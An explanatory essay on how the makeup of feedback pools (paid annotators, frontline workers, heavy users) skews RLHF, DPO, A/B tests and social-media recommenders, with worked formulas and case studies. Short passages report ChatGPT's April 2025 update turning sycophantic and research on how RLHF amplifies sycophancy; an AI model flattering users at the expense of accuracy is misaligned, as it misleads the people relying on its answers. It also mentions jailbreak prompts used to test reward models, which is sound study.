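# Whose feedback trains AI systems: annotators, frontline workers and heavy users as the source of the training signal

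## Who supplies the feedback that AI systems learn from?

Developers tune chatbots, recommender systems and workplace assistants using ratings, rankings, corrections and clicks as feedback on what the systems should produce more of. Much of this feedback comes from a fairly small set of people. Some are annotators, whom developers pay to rate, rank, label or write answers. Others are frontline workers, who use a tool while serving someone else, or heavy users, who interact and react far more than the typical user does. Any of them can become an intermediary, someone whose judgements or actions the system learns from in place of those of its end users, the people whose interests it should serve. A patient, for example, is the end user of a tool that only the doctor operates.

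Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold on an answer and pick a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used these hearts. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers drew a million examples from live traffic, each containing the recent conversation, the chatbot's answer, and a 1 if the answer got a heart or a 0 if it did not. They chose the examples so that a tenth had hearts, a hundred times the share in real traffic. A 0 could come from a reader who disliked the answer, liked it but moved on, or never discovered the gesture.

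The team trained a separate model on these examples to score answers by how likely they were to get a heart. The language model wrote four answers to a prompt, the team used this score to pick the best, and training shifted the model towards producing answers like it. Two other scores, for helpfulness and safety, came from annotators' judgements and had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The heart score had a weight of 0.1 in one version of the chatbot, 0.3 in another and zero in a third.

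Meta then ran an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares what they do. Each version answered at least a million prompts. In the version that gave the heart score the most weight, the share of answers that got a heart rose by 28%, from 0.1% to 0.128%. The answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, for everyone assigned to that version, including people who had never tapped a heart. The test also measured success in hearts, so users who never tap them could not show a preference at either stage.

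### From a preference to a changed model

Meta's procedure is a variant of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The standard recipe goes back to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built from GPT-3 and that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. It has three steps:

1. Annotators write good answers to sample prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
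2. Annotators compare several of the model's own answers to the same prompt. Each comparison gives a preference pair: two answers, with a record of which one the person preferred. The developer trains a reward model on the pairs to predict which answers people will favour.
3. The model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

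OpenAI's annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time, so one ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and the usual assumption links those numbers to people's choices like this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers A. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and at two points it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for who made each choice, so a careful expert's choice counts the same as a bored newcomer's unless the developer adjusts for the difference.

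Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model. For each preference pair, the program checks how far training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the frozen copy, does the same for the rejected answer, and adjusts the model to widen the gap in favour of the preferred one. In symbols, with π for the model in training, π₀ for the frozen copy, and β for a constant that governs how closely the model must stay to that copy, training reduces

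−log σ(β · [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))])

where A is the preferred answer and σ is the S-shaped function from the previous formula. DPO is simpler and cheaper to run, but it learns from exactly the same pairs, so it inherits whatever is odd about the people who supplied them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he was still revising in November 2026, adds a caution about what a pair contains: the preferred answer is only the better of those on the screen, and both may be wrong.

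Feedback is explicit when people give a rating on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a ranking, and implicit when a developer infers a rating from ordinary behaviour, such as a click, an accepted edit or a return visit the next day. Han and colleagues call heart emoji reactions implicit, but a user who long-presses an answer and chooses an emoji is rating it deliberately, so "explicit" is the better word.

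Follow-up messages are implicit feedback because people write them to get a better answer, and developers mine them afterwards. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected critical follow-ups from real conversations and used a model to classify whether each one should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model classified 47.9% of them that way, and a human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications. The rest were more like a user asking for a pasta recipe and then mentioning that it should be vegan, which is a useful correction for that user but shouldn't change the recipe for everyone else.

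### Who gives feedback, who operates, who bears the consequences

The phrase "user feedback" conflates three roles: giving the feedback, operating the system, and being affected by what it does. A programmer who corrects a coding assistant on her own project fills all three, but the roles often fall to different people.

InstructGPT's annotators ranked answers to prompts that users had typed into OpenAI's test interface. They had to infer what each user wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they could guess wrong. If a user wanted a blunt review of a cover letter and the annotator rewarded a kind one, the user could end up sending a weak letter, with no consequence for the annotator.

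When frontline workers use an AI system, the person who gives the feedback may not be the person who relies on the output. Suppose nurses at a clinic use a tool that drafts replies to patients' messages, and the developer trains it on the drafts that nurses send unchanged. The nurse operates the tool and supplies the feedback, but the patient acts on the reply, which may have been quick to approve and left out when to come back. Ouyang and colleagues noted a similar split between OpenAI's business customers and the people who use their products. Some businesses might want a model that keeps users on their platform for as long as possible, which those users may not want.

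When feedback comes from heavy users, the split between those who give it and those affected by it is harder to see, because everyone involved is a user. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening, and marks its warmest messages with a heart, is giving feedback on her own conversations. Another person opens the same chatbot twice a year to ask whether two medicines are safe to take together. He uses the chatbot and bears the consequences of its answers, but he leaves no feedback, and the model that answers him has learned partly from hers.

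### Four gaps between the feedback pool and the end users

The target population of a training signal is the group whose preferences or interests it should represent. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, compare building a preference dataset to conducting a survey, in which a narrow choice of respondents biases the result. The comparison is useful, but survey respondents normally each answer the same questions once. Feedback is rarely collected that way, so the pool of people who give it can differ more from the end users.

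A gap in composition exists when the feedback pool contains different kinds of people from the target population, or the same kinds in different proportions. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF experiment, argued that annotators should include members of the groups a model will affect.

When some people supply much more feedback than others, the total leans towards them. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI system that answered questions by searching the web, 56 contractors produced the training data, and the top five produced about half of it. How far such an imbalance can tilt a model depends on more than the number of contributors. Developers can limit the imbalance when they collect data. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from any one user account, although this cap did not even out how many rankings each annotator supplied.

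A gap in occasion also arises when the interactions people react to differ from their interactions overall. This gap depends on response propensity, the probability that a given person leaves feedback on a given interaction. In Han and colleagues' data, hearts clustered in emotional bonding with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them to close a conversation. Even a representative pool of users would give a skewed picture if they reacted only when ending a conversation.

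Finally, there is a gap in incentives when the feedback that earns someone pay, approval or an easier day differs from the feedback that would serve the end user. The data collection for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) is an ordinary example. The labelling company Scale AI mixed in test items on which several trusted annotators had already agreed and tracked how each freelancer did, and the researchers discarded the data of workers who did badly. This is a reasonable way to catch careless work, but it also means that a freelancer's answers are kept only if they tend to match those of the trusted annotators, whatever the eventual reader would have preferred.

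### The annotator pool, then and now

The small group of contractors whose feedback trained InstructGPT remains the best-documented commercial annotator pool. OpenAI hired about 40 people through the freelancing site Upwork and through Scale AI. It selected them partly for how often they agreed with its own researchers on rankings and on flagging sensitive text, with a soft cutoff of 75% for each. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, about three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The contractors ranked outputs for some 33,000 training prompts, an average of roughly 800 each.

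These annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons to save money. A different annotator would therefore have labeled roughly one comparison in four differently. Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the model had merely learned the preferences of its particular annotators. A new group, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group. This is decent evidence against overfitting to 40 individuals, but much weaker evidence about users at large, since the new group came from the same two suppliers.

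Nobody outside the laboratories can describe the annotators of a current model in the same detail. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers gather their data, found no further information on annotators for GPT-4 and its successors. It is just as unclear how much feedback comes from each group or channel. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, though he gives a fair idea of which sources are used.

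Professional workforces still produce preference data under contract. Even a smaller order costs around $500,000 and takes about six weeks, and the leading laboratories regard this data as an advantage over competitors. Annotators skilled in mathematical reasoning or coding are scarce, so developers have to book them weeks ahead. Models have largely replaced people in writing ordinary sample answers, and much of the remaining human work is composing prompts and doing tasks at the edge of what models can do.

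Companies including Meta and OpenAI have also trained models on users' live reactions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. Many products also show users two answers and ask which is better. Some applications use that choice to train the next model and others only to compare versions, and users usually cannot tell which.

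AI models supply a growing share of the feedback, largely because they are cheaper than human raters. Lambert estimates that a single human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model uses a written principle to pick the better of two answers. Other developers have a model grade answers against a rubric, a checklist specific to the prompt. When a program can verify the result, as with a mathematics problem or a piece of code, training can do without preference judgements. This kind of training has grown quickly, so human feedback now matters most for tone, advice and judgements about what is helpful, which programs cannot verify in this way.

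Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but more bias. Given the four gaps, the claim that human data has little bias seems generous. An experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues supports the concern that AI raters are biased. They planted errors in good answers, such as changing a database command to delete every account instead of only the inactive ones, then had models revise the answers with and without a simulated user's comment. When only the revision made with the comment fixed the error, a strong AI judge, which could also declare a tie, preferred that revision 81% of the time if a small model had done the revising, but only 55% of the time if a larger model had. On real conversations the figures fell to 54% and 34%, but these are less reliable because the researchers' test of whether a problem had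 been fixed matched human checks poorly.

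## How can a minority of feedback-givers decide what a model does?

A developer that pools feedback counts ratings, and people differ widely in how many they leave. A group's weight in the pool is the product of three numbers: its share of the users (s), the number of interactions each member has (m), and its response propensity (q). If p is the share of the group that prefers answer style A to style B, then

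share of feedback favouring A = Σ(s × m × q × p) / Σ(s × m × q)

where Σ means adding up over all the groups. The share of users who favour A is just Σ(s × p). The two figures match if every group leaves the same amount of feedback per person, or if all the groups want the same thing. Otherwise they can be far apart.

Take an imaginary chatbot with 1,000 users:

| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
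| Number of users | 100 | 900 |
| Messages per user per week | 50 | 5 |
| Share of messages rated | 2% | 0.5% |
| Ratings per week | 100 | 22.5 |
| Share preferring style A | 70% | 40% |

The heavy users are a tenth of all users but supply 82% of the ratings. Each week, 70 of their ratings and 9 of the light users' ratings favour A. Together these make up 64.5% of the pool, although only 43% of users prefer A. A developer looking at the pool would conclude that A is the more popular style, when most users prefer B.

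In this example, heavy use matters more than eagerness to rate. If both groups rated the same fraction of their messages, 56% of the pool would favour A. If they sent equally many messages but kept their different rating habits, the figure would be 49%. Heavy users supply 82% of the ratings, but a third would be enough to bring the pool to an even split.

A person who uses a product ten times as much arguably has more at stake and should count for more. If every message counts equally, support for A is 56%, so which style should win depends on whether the developer gives equal weight to people or to messages. The pool's 64.5% is too high either way. A developer that knows which group each rating came from can give the heavy users' ratings less weight.

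### What a single reward model learns from a mixed group

If each rating is a choice between an answer in style A and one in style B, the Bradley–Terry model converts the gap between their reward scores into the chance that a person prefers A. The gap is then r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of choices that went to A. The pool's 64.5% therefore puts A ahead by 0.60, while feedback that matched the users would put A behind by 0.28. Heavy users alone would put A ahead by 0.85 and light users alone would put it behind by 0.41, so the learned gap matches neither group's preferences. The reward model would learn the same 0.60 from 1,000 identical people who each had a mild preference for A.

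Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who made the choice. They proved that, with hidden context, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by its average chance of winning a comparison with the other answers.

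Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that the model's scores rank answers by their actual average win rates. Training stops when changing any one answer's score would no longer improve the fit. At that point, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so it also means a higher actual average.

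Under the Borda rule, which scores each answer by its average win rate against the others, a minority can get its preferred answer chosen without supplying any extra feedback. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, A, C. A beats B with 60% of annotators and beats C with all of them, so its average win rate is 80%. B's average is 70%, so A wins. If the 40% instead rank the answers B, C, A, A's average falls to 60% while B's stays at 70%, so B wins even though 60% of annotators still choose A over B. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these choices puts B about 0.3 ahead of A, as if 58% of people preferred B.

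The 40% might sincerely dislike A, or they might be exaggerating to help B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators, like voters in Borda elections, have an incentive to misreport their preferences this way. Exaggerating deliberately would require some knowledge of which answers are close rivals, which an ordinary annotator rarely has.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves the majority a little reading, but some of the others may never find out how they could afford college. If the developer could measure and average the benefit to each student, mentioning the grant would score higher.

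Pooling is much less harmful when people disagree only because of random mistakes. If the noise is the same for every answer, the reward model still ranks the answers by their average benefit. But when the disagreement is real, no algorithm can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with one comparison per annotator, a population that is indifferent between two answers gives the same results as one split between two groups with strong opposing preferences. Asking each annotator for two comparisons can reveal the difference under some conditions, if the developer records which choices came from the same person.

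Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when a real dataset mixes two kinds of judgement. They trained reward models on a public Anthropic dataset in which half of the comparisons record which answer was more helpful and the other half record which was less harmful. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained only on the harmlessness half and 25% for the model trained on both. The combined model was trained without any record of which instruction the annotators had followed for each choice.

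Their proposed remedy predicts a range of scores for each answer, which is wide when people judge the answer by conflicting standards. In the better of two versions, scoring answers by the low end of the range cut the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The result is encouraging, but the rule is deliberately cautious and marks down any answer that divides people, including one that a minority badly needs.

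The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score, but a real reward model has to score every answer with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can misrank even a pair on which all annotators agree. They also note that many developers take a majority vote among annotators before training the reward model. This removes the minority's choices from the data.

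### How training enlarges a small lead

The reinforcement learning step can turn a modest lead in the reward into near-total dominance. The penalty that keeps the model near its starting point is a constant, β, times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. When training maximises the reward minus this penalty, the ideal solution has a known form:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

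Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and π(y) is the probability after training. With two styles, training multiplies the odds of A by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β). Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that β is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. (Some papers use β for the inverse of this number.)

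Suppose β is 0.1 and the starting model uses each style half the time. The pool's lead of 0.60 multiplies the odds of A by about 390, so the trained model uses A 99.7% of the time. If the reward matched the users' preferences instead, the model would use A about 6% of the time, so the developer's choice of whose ratings to count determines which style dominates. If β were 1, the model trained on the pool's ratings would use A 64.5% of the time, the same as A's share of the pool.

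These figures simplify real training. Developers often stop before reaching the ideal solution and combine several rewards, as Meta did with its heart score. The result also depends on how often the starting model uses each style. If it used style A only 1% of the time, the same reward would bring A to about 80%. A style that the starting model never uses stays at zero whatever its reward, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out.

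Picking the highest-scoring of several answers, as Meta's team did with four, has a similar effect without a KL penalty. If half the answers are in style A and half in style B, and the reward model always scores A above B, however slightly, the highest-scoring of four will be in style A 94% of the time. In practice, answers differ in other ways, so a difference in quality would often outweigh a tiny scoring advantage for one style.

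*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when either method makes a behaviour more common. With mild optimisation, this happens if answers that show the behaviour get higher rewards on average than answers that don't. With stronger optimisation, a few answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh the average. Optimisation amplifies a bias already in the reward, so the bias must come from the feedback or from how the reward model learned from it.

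Some amplification is useful. If 80% of annotators pick the correct answer to a factual question and the rest get it wrong, a good model should give the correct answer nearly every time. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this, but they propose a training method that controls the variety of the model's answers separately from its closeness to the starting model. At one setting, the method reproduces the proportions in the feedback. In the 1,000-user example, it would undo the jump from 64.5% to 99.7%, but it would leave the gap between 64.5% and 43% because it learns from the same ratings.

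### Heavy users in A/B tests

Developers usually run an A/B test before they release a new version, and a short test again gives heavy users extra weight. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft study, gives the example of a website with 200 users. Half are heavy users who visit every day, and half are light users who have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test includes all 100 heavy users and about 50 light users, so heavy users make up about two thirds of the test but half of the population.

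A longer test gives light users more time to appear. Someone who visits with probability p on any day has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of appearing in a test that lasts k days. In the 200-user example, heavy users' share of the people in the test falls to 57% after two days and is almost exactly half after a week. Real websites also have people who hardly ever visit, and a user with a 1% chance of visiting each day has only a 13% chance of appearing in a two-week test.

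When many users visit very rarely, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the length of the test, so doubling the length only halves the bias. The bias is approximately the true effect times f(0)/k, where f(0) is the density of users whose daily chance of visiting is close to zero. If there are no such users, f(0) is zero and the bias fades faster.

The researchers use this pattern to correct the estimate with a jackknife, a statistical method that recalculates a result with part of the data left out:

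1. Estimate the effect of the new version from all k days.
2. Leave out one day and estimate it again. Repeat this for each day and average the results.
3. Multiply the full estimate by k, and subtract k − 1 times the average from step 2.

If the estimate after k days is the true effect plus b/k for some constant b, the subtraction cancels b and leaves the true effect.

They tested the method on simulated 14-day experiments in which the true effect was one third. The ordinary estimate was too high by 0.022, or about 7% of the effect, and the jackknife reduced the average error to −0.002, indistinguishable from zero. In a second simulation, the effect was larger when a feature was new to the user, which violated the method's assumptions, but the error still fell from 0.037 to 0.013.

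The method assumes that users don't influence one another, that each user's habits stay the same throughout the test, and that the new version doesn't change how often people visit. The last assumption is a problem for a chatbot update designed to bring people back more often. The jackknife corrects only for users who haven't appeared yet. If the developer measures success by the total number of hearts or messages, heavy users still count for more even after every user has appeared.

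Early test results can mislead a product team when the first participants include more heavy users. Wang, Huang and Han (2025), in *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling*, describe a test on the Chinese platform WeChat of a new search ranking that favoured the kind of content a user had viewed in the previous week. The test enrolled 333,870 users over nine days. The new ranking appeared to increase clicks for the first four days, but had no significant effect from the fifth day on. The early arrivals included more heavy users, whose longer histories gave the ranking more data to use. A team that stopped the test after four days would have launched a feature with no significant effect on the average user's clicks.

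The researchers then estimated how likely each type of user was to have appeared by a given day, and used this to adjust the results and warn against stopping too early. They tested the method on 600 WeChat experiments that had run long enough for the results to settle. Compared with the usual practice of stopping once the sample is large enough, the method detected 28–37% more of the effective changes and cut false alarms by 17–29%.

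Microsoft's later experience is more reassuring. Mahmoudzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments*, compared two rules for choosing which users and days to include when analyzing a test. They found that the bias from the simpler rule was small and generally didn't change the decision to release a feature. But they looked mainly at differences between weekdays and weekends, and left comparing heavy and light users to future work.

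### Why more feedback from the same people does not help

The 1,000-user example assumed that, within each group, people who rate want the same things as people who stay silent, which is often false. Statisticians call data "missing at random" when the chance that a rating is missing depends only on information they have observed, and "missing not at random" when it depends on the missing rating itself, for example because people skip songs they feel lukewarm about.

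In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) describe a 2006 study of listeners to Yahoo's internet radio service. Asked how often they rated songs, 94% of listeners said "very often" for songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. The researchers then had each listener rate ten songs picked at random, and compared these with the ratings 5,400 of them had previously chosen to give. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among the random songs.

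That difference arose partly because the service played people more of what they already liked. When a listener had rated the same song both ways, the two ratings agreed well. The listeners' standards had therefore stayed much the same, and the gap came from which songs they had heard and chosen to rate.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper by Meta researchers, reports that users often don't give a thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question, but wait for the final answer. A reward model trained on those reactions learned to score long answers higher than clarifying questions.

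*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the probability that a user gives feedback such as copying an answer as the probability that she likes the answer multiplied by the probability that she is in a situation where she would copy something. Suppose users like 60% of a chatbot's factual answers and copy half of the ones they like, so they copy 30% of all factual answers. They like 80% of its conversational replies but copy only 5% of those they like, or 4% of the total. A model that treats copying as approval will score the factual answers far higher, even though users like the conversational replies more often.

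More data would make the 4% copy rate more precise, but it wouldn't show how many replies users like. They could like 80% of replies and copy 5% of those, or like 8% and copy half. The researchers' method uses the text of each exchange to estimate liking and copying separately. They prove that it is unbiased if it correctly infers the probability that the user liked each uncopied answer. They tested it on datasets of explicit ratings, hiding some of the ratings according to rules they chose. On a live product, the developer could not directly check those estimates.

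An identity that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018 shows why volume doesn't cure a skewed pool:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the difference between the average opinion among people who respond and the average among everyone. Here ρ is the correlation between responding and holding the opinion, f is the fraction of the population that responds, and σ measures how much opinions vary. The same identity applies to messages instead of people. If a chatbot collects ratings for twice as long, the numbers of rated and unrated messages both double, so f stays the same. If the same kinds of people keep rating, ρ also stays the same, and the error doesn't shrink.

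When f is small, even a tiny correlation can cause a large error. If users rate one message in a thousand, the middle term is about 32. If opinion is split roughly evenly, a correlation of just 0.01 between rating a message and preferring style A would then inflate A's support by about 16 percentage points.

Election polls allow a check on this reasoning because the true result eventually comes out. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined a survey of 60,000 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. The pollsters had matched respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race, but Trump's supporters were still slightly less likely to take part, with a correlation of about −0.004 between supporting him and responding. For estimating Trump's vote share, the 4,222 responses from Texas were about as accurate as a random sample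 of 19 people, and the 88 responses from Wyoming were about as accurate as a random sample of 17.

By the same measure, the pool in the 1,000-user example is about as accurate as a random survey of five users, which would typically miss the true 43% by as much as the pool does. After one week, with 122 ratings, the usual margin of error around 64.5% would be about 8 points. After 100 weeks it would be less than 1 point, so the developer would be far more confident in the same wrong answer.

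A large, skewed pool can still help detect changes over time. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a defence of a COVID survey that drew about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users, argues that this kind of error measure does not show whether a survey tracks trends well. A sudden rise in thumbs-down ratings after an update is worth investigating, as long as similar people were rating before and after.

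Chooi also corrected much of the polling error. Adjusting the 2024 figures with the average correlation from the 2016 election cut the typical error in Trump's state vote shares from 13 points to 5. This worked because the 2016 results had shown how far off the earlier poll was, and the bias had stayed similar. A chatbot developer has no election result to compare with, so to measure its own error it would have to ask a random sample of users what they prefer and get answers from people who normally never rate anything.

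## What did recommender systems learn from their most active users?

Social networks faced the problem of lopsided feedback well before chatbots did. Their recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts each person sees, learn mostly from likes, comments and shares. An engagement-ranked feed predicts how a user will react to each available post and puts the posts with the highest scores first. In simplified form,

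score = Σ (points for an action × chance that this user takes it)

where the sum is over the different kinds of action. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds in April 2023, such as replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Facebook gave a like one point and an emoji reaction more, according to WNYC's *Facebook's 'Superusers'*, a radio interview about a study of the site's heaviest users.

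Suppose a like earns 1 point and a comment earns 10. If a user has a 20% chance of liking a pleasant post and a 1% chance of commenting on it, the post scores 0.3. An infuriating post with a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a comment scores 0.65, so it appears first.

Each interaction also becomes training data for later predictions. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) explains that a Facebook user who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts therefore had more influence than one who interacted with 15. If every interaction counts equally, the more active user has 100 times as much influence.

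Facebook disputes that its most active users decide what others see. Quay, in *How toxic superusers determine what everyone else sees on Facebook*, quotes a company statement that the feed is ranked by "what we predict each person wants to see". But when a user has done little, a personalised prediction has to borrow from other people. Suppose a simple model estimates what share of a user's future interactions will be with political posts:

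estimate = (n × the user's own share + k × everyone's share) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of interactions the user has had, and k sets how much evidence the model needs before it relies mainly on the user's own record. Suppose k is 50, and political posts make up 60% of all users' interactions but only 20% of this user's. After 1,500 interactions, the model estimates this user's share at 21%, close to the true 20%. After 15 interactions, it estimates 51%. Real feeds use far more elaborate models, but they also have the least data on light users, so predictions for these users depend most on pooled data to which they contribute little.

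### Facebook's attempt to limit hyperactive users

In a 2016 presentation that Horwitz and Seetharaman obtained, Facebook sociologist Monica Lee reported that extremist content was thriving in more than a third of large German political groups on the site. A subset of hyperactive users had a disproportionate influence on these groups, most of which were private or secret. Facebook's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all joins to extremist groups.

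In January 2017 Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system, took over Facebook's news feed integrity team. His team found that hyperactive accounts were far more partisan than normal users and more likely to behave suspiciously. Some were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested that they were bots or were run by people working in shifts. Horwitz, in *Broken Code Quotes*, a page of passages from his book about Facebook, compares the site to a democracy in which people could vote as often as they liked.

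Within months the team proposed "Sparing Sharing", which would have reduced the spread of content that hyperactive users favoured disproportionately. The far left and far right would have lost the most influence, and people in the middle would have gained some. Facebook's data scientists also expected the change to make the site harder to manipulate, since organised campaigns often rely on a few very active accounts.

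Joel Kaplan, the company's policy chief, and other executives objected. According to people familiar with his comments, Kaplan asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop whose members became super-sharers to promote their cookies. He later said he did not remember the example, but that he had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings. The executives also worried about political bias, because such changes affected conservatives more than liberals in the United States. Gomez Uribe agreed that they did, but said the opposite was true in other countries.

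The Girl Scout objection is fair against a rule that penalises people for being active, but weaker against Sparing Sharing, which looked at whether a post's support came disproportionately from hyperactive users. Cookie posts that ordinary users also liked would have lost less reach, and many shares from the troop alone were poor evidence that anyone else wanted to see the posts. Still, a small club's posts might matter a lot to its few members, and a penalty that ignored who was receiving the posts could hide them from those members.

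The dispute went to Mark Zuckerberg, who told the team to adopt the proposal but cut its weighting by 80%. Facebook never published the formula, but if the original would have lowered a post's score by 50%, the weakened version might have lowered it by about 10%. Gomez Uribe left within the year. The integrity teams won some other changes, including one that promoted news stories that a broad range of users engaged with. X's Community Notes similarly looks for agreement among raters who usually disagree.

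Facebook also publicly announced a measure against heavy sharers. In *Showing More Informative Links in News Feed*, Mosseri (2017) wrote that a "tiny group" of people shared vast numbers of public posts every day, and that their links tended to include clickbait, sensationalism and misinformation. Facebook would give less prominence to links that this group shared more often than regular sharers did. Fortune (2017) reported that the change did not affect the group's photos or other posts. The measure resembled Sparing Sharing, but it is unclear whether it was the diluted version of that proposal.

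Meta, Facebook's parent company, writes in ranking guidelines published by 2024 that it wants the feed to be "representative of the whole community" and not only of people who share excessively. But the rule attached to this aim covers only artificial boosting, such as using fake accounts or coordinating many pages to spread the same content. It would not stop a sincere person from sharing a hundred posts a day, even though Meta's reason would also apply to that person.

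### How few people produce most of the activity

Matthew Hindman, Nathaniel Lubin and Trevor Davis published the best-known outside measurement in *The Atlantic* in 2022. They studied activity from 2020 on public Facebook pages and groups, including the 500 US pages with the most engagement, according to Legally Sociable's *The superusers of Facebook* (2022). Quay reports that they observed 52 million users. The top 1% of accounts produced 35% of the interactions and the top 3% produced 52%, according to passages from the article on the annotation site Hypothesis (2022). On average, an account in the top 3% therefore interacted about 35 times as much as one in the other 97%.

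The researchers took a random sample of 30,000 users and looked at what the most active 1%, or 300 people, were doing. Of these, 219 had posted at least 25 public comments in two months. The researchers judged that 68% of the 219 (about 149 people, or half of the original 300) had spread misinformation, posted spam, made bigoted comments or wished violence on their opponents, and most of this group had done several of these things. Some accounts had posted a one-word comment such as "yes" dozens of times, which is an easy way to raise a post's score if a comment earns more points than a like.

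The study had not been peer reviewed when it appeared. It measured what users did, which is easier to observe than what other people saw as a result. Lubin told WNYC that the team did not know exactly how the ranking algorithm worked. The data also left out private activity, such as exchanges between friends, which Facebook's feed could learn from too.

Facebook had already published some evidence for its claim that engagement alone does not determine reach. Facebook (2020) listed the US pages that reached the most people in the week after the last presidential debate, and the list looked very different from the one for engagement. A page with a small, devoted following can collect thousands of comments without reaching many people. But lists of top pages cannot show how much heavy users' comments changed the order of posts in anyone's feed.

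German data show a similar concentration of activity. *Individual users' participation on political Facebook pages* covers more than 2.5 million people who interacted with 320 pages of the major parties in 2017. It reports that a large share took part only once, while a much more active group wrote most of the comments. Members of this group commented on many pages, even across party lines.

Researchers who analysed comments and likes on German parties' posts also found that hyperactive users became opinion leaders and influenced which topics received attention. They then trained recommendation algorithms on simulated political networks. The algorithms made different suggestions when the training took hyperactive behaviour into account, and the researchers could manipulate them by placing hyperactive users at chosen points in the network. This experiment is more direct evidence of influence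 than a count of comments, although the networks were artificial.

Engagement can differ widely from public support. Before the 2019 European elections, the far-right party AfD had about 12% support in a German poll but received 70% of the Facebook engagement on party posts containing certain election keywords, according to DFRLab's *Far-Right Populists Dominate German Facebook Ahead of EP Elections*. The AfD also posted more than its rivals, but that explains only part of the gap. Over a longer period, it published 1.2 times as many posts as all the other parties combined but received four times as many comments, according to the Institute for Data, Democracy, and Politics' *Suspicious Election Campaign Activity on Facebook*. Enthusiastic supporters, fake accounts and Facebook's feed could have contributed to the rest.

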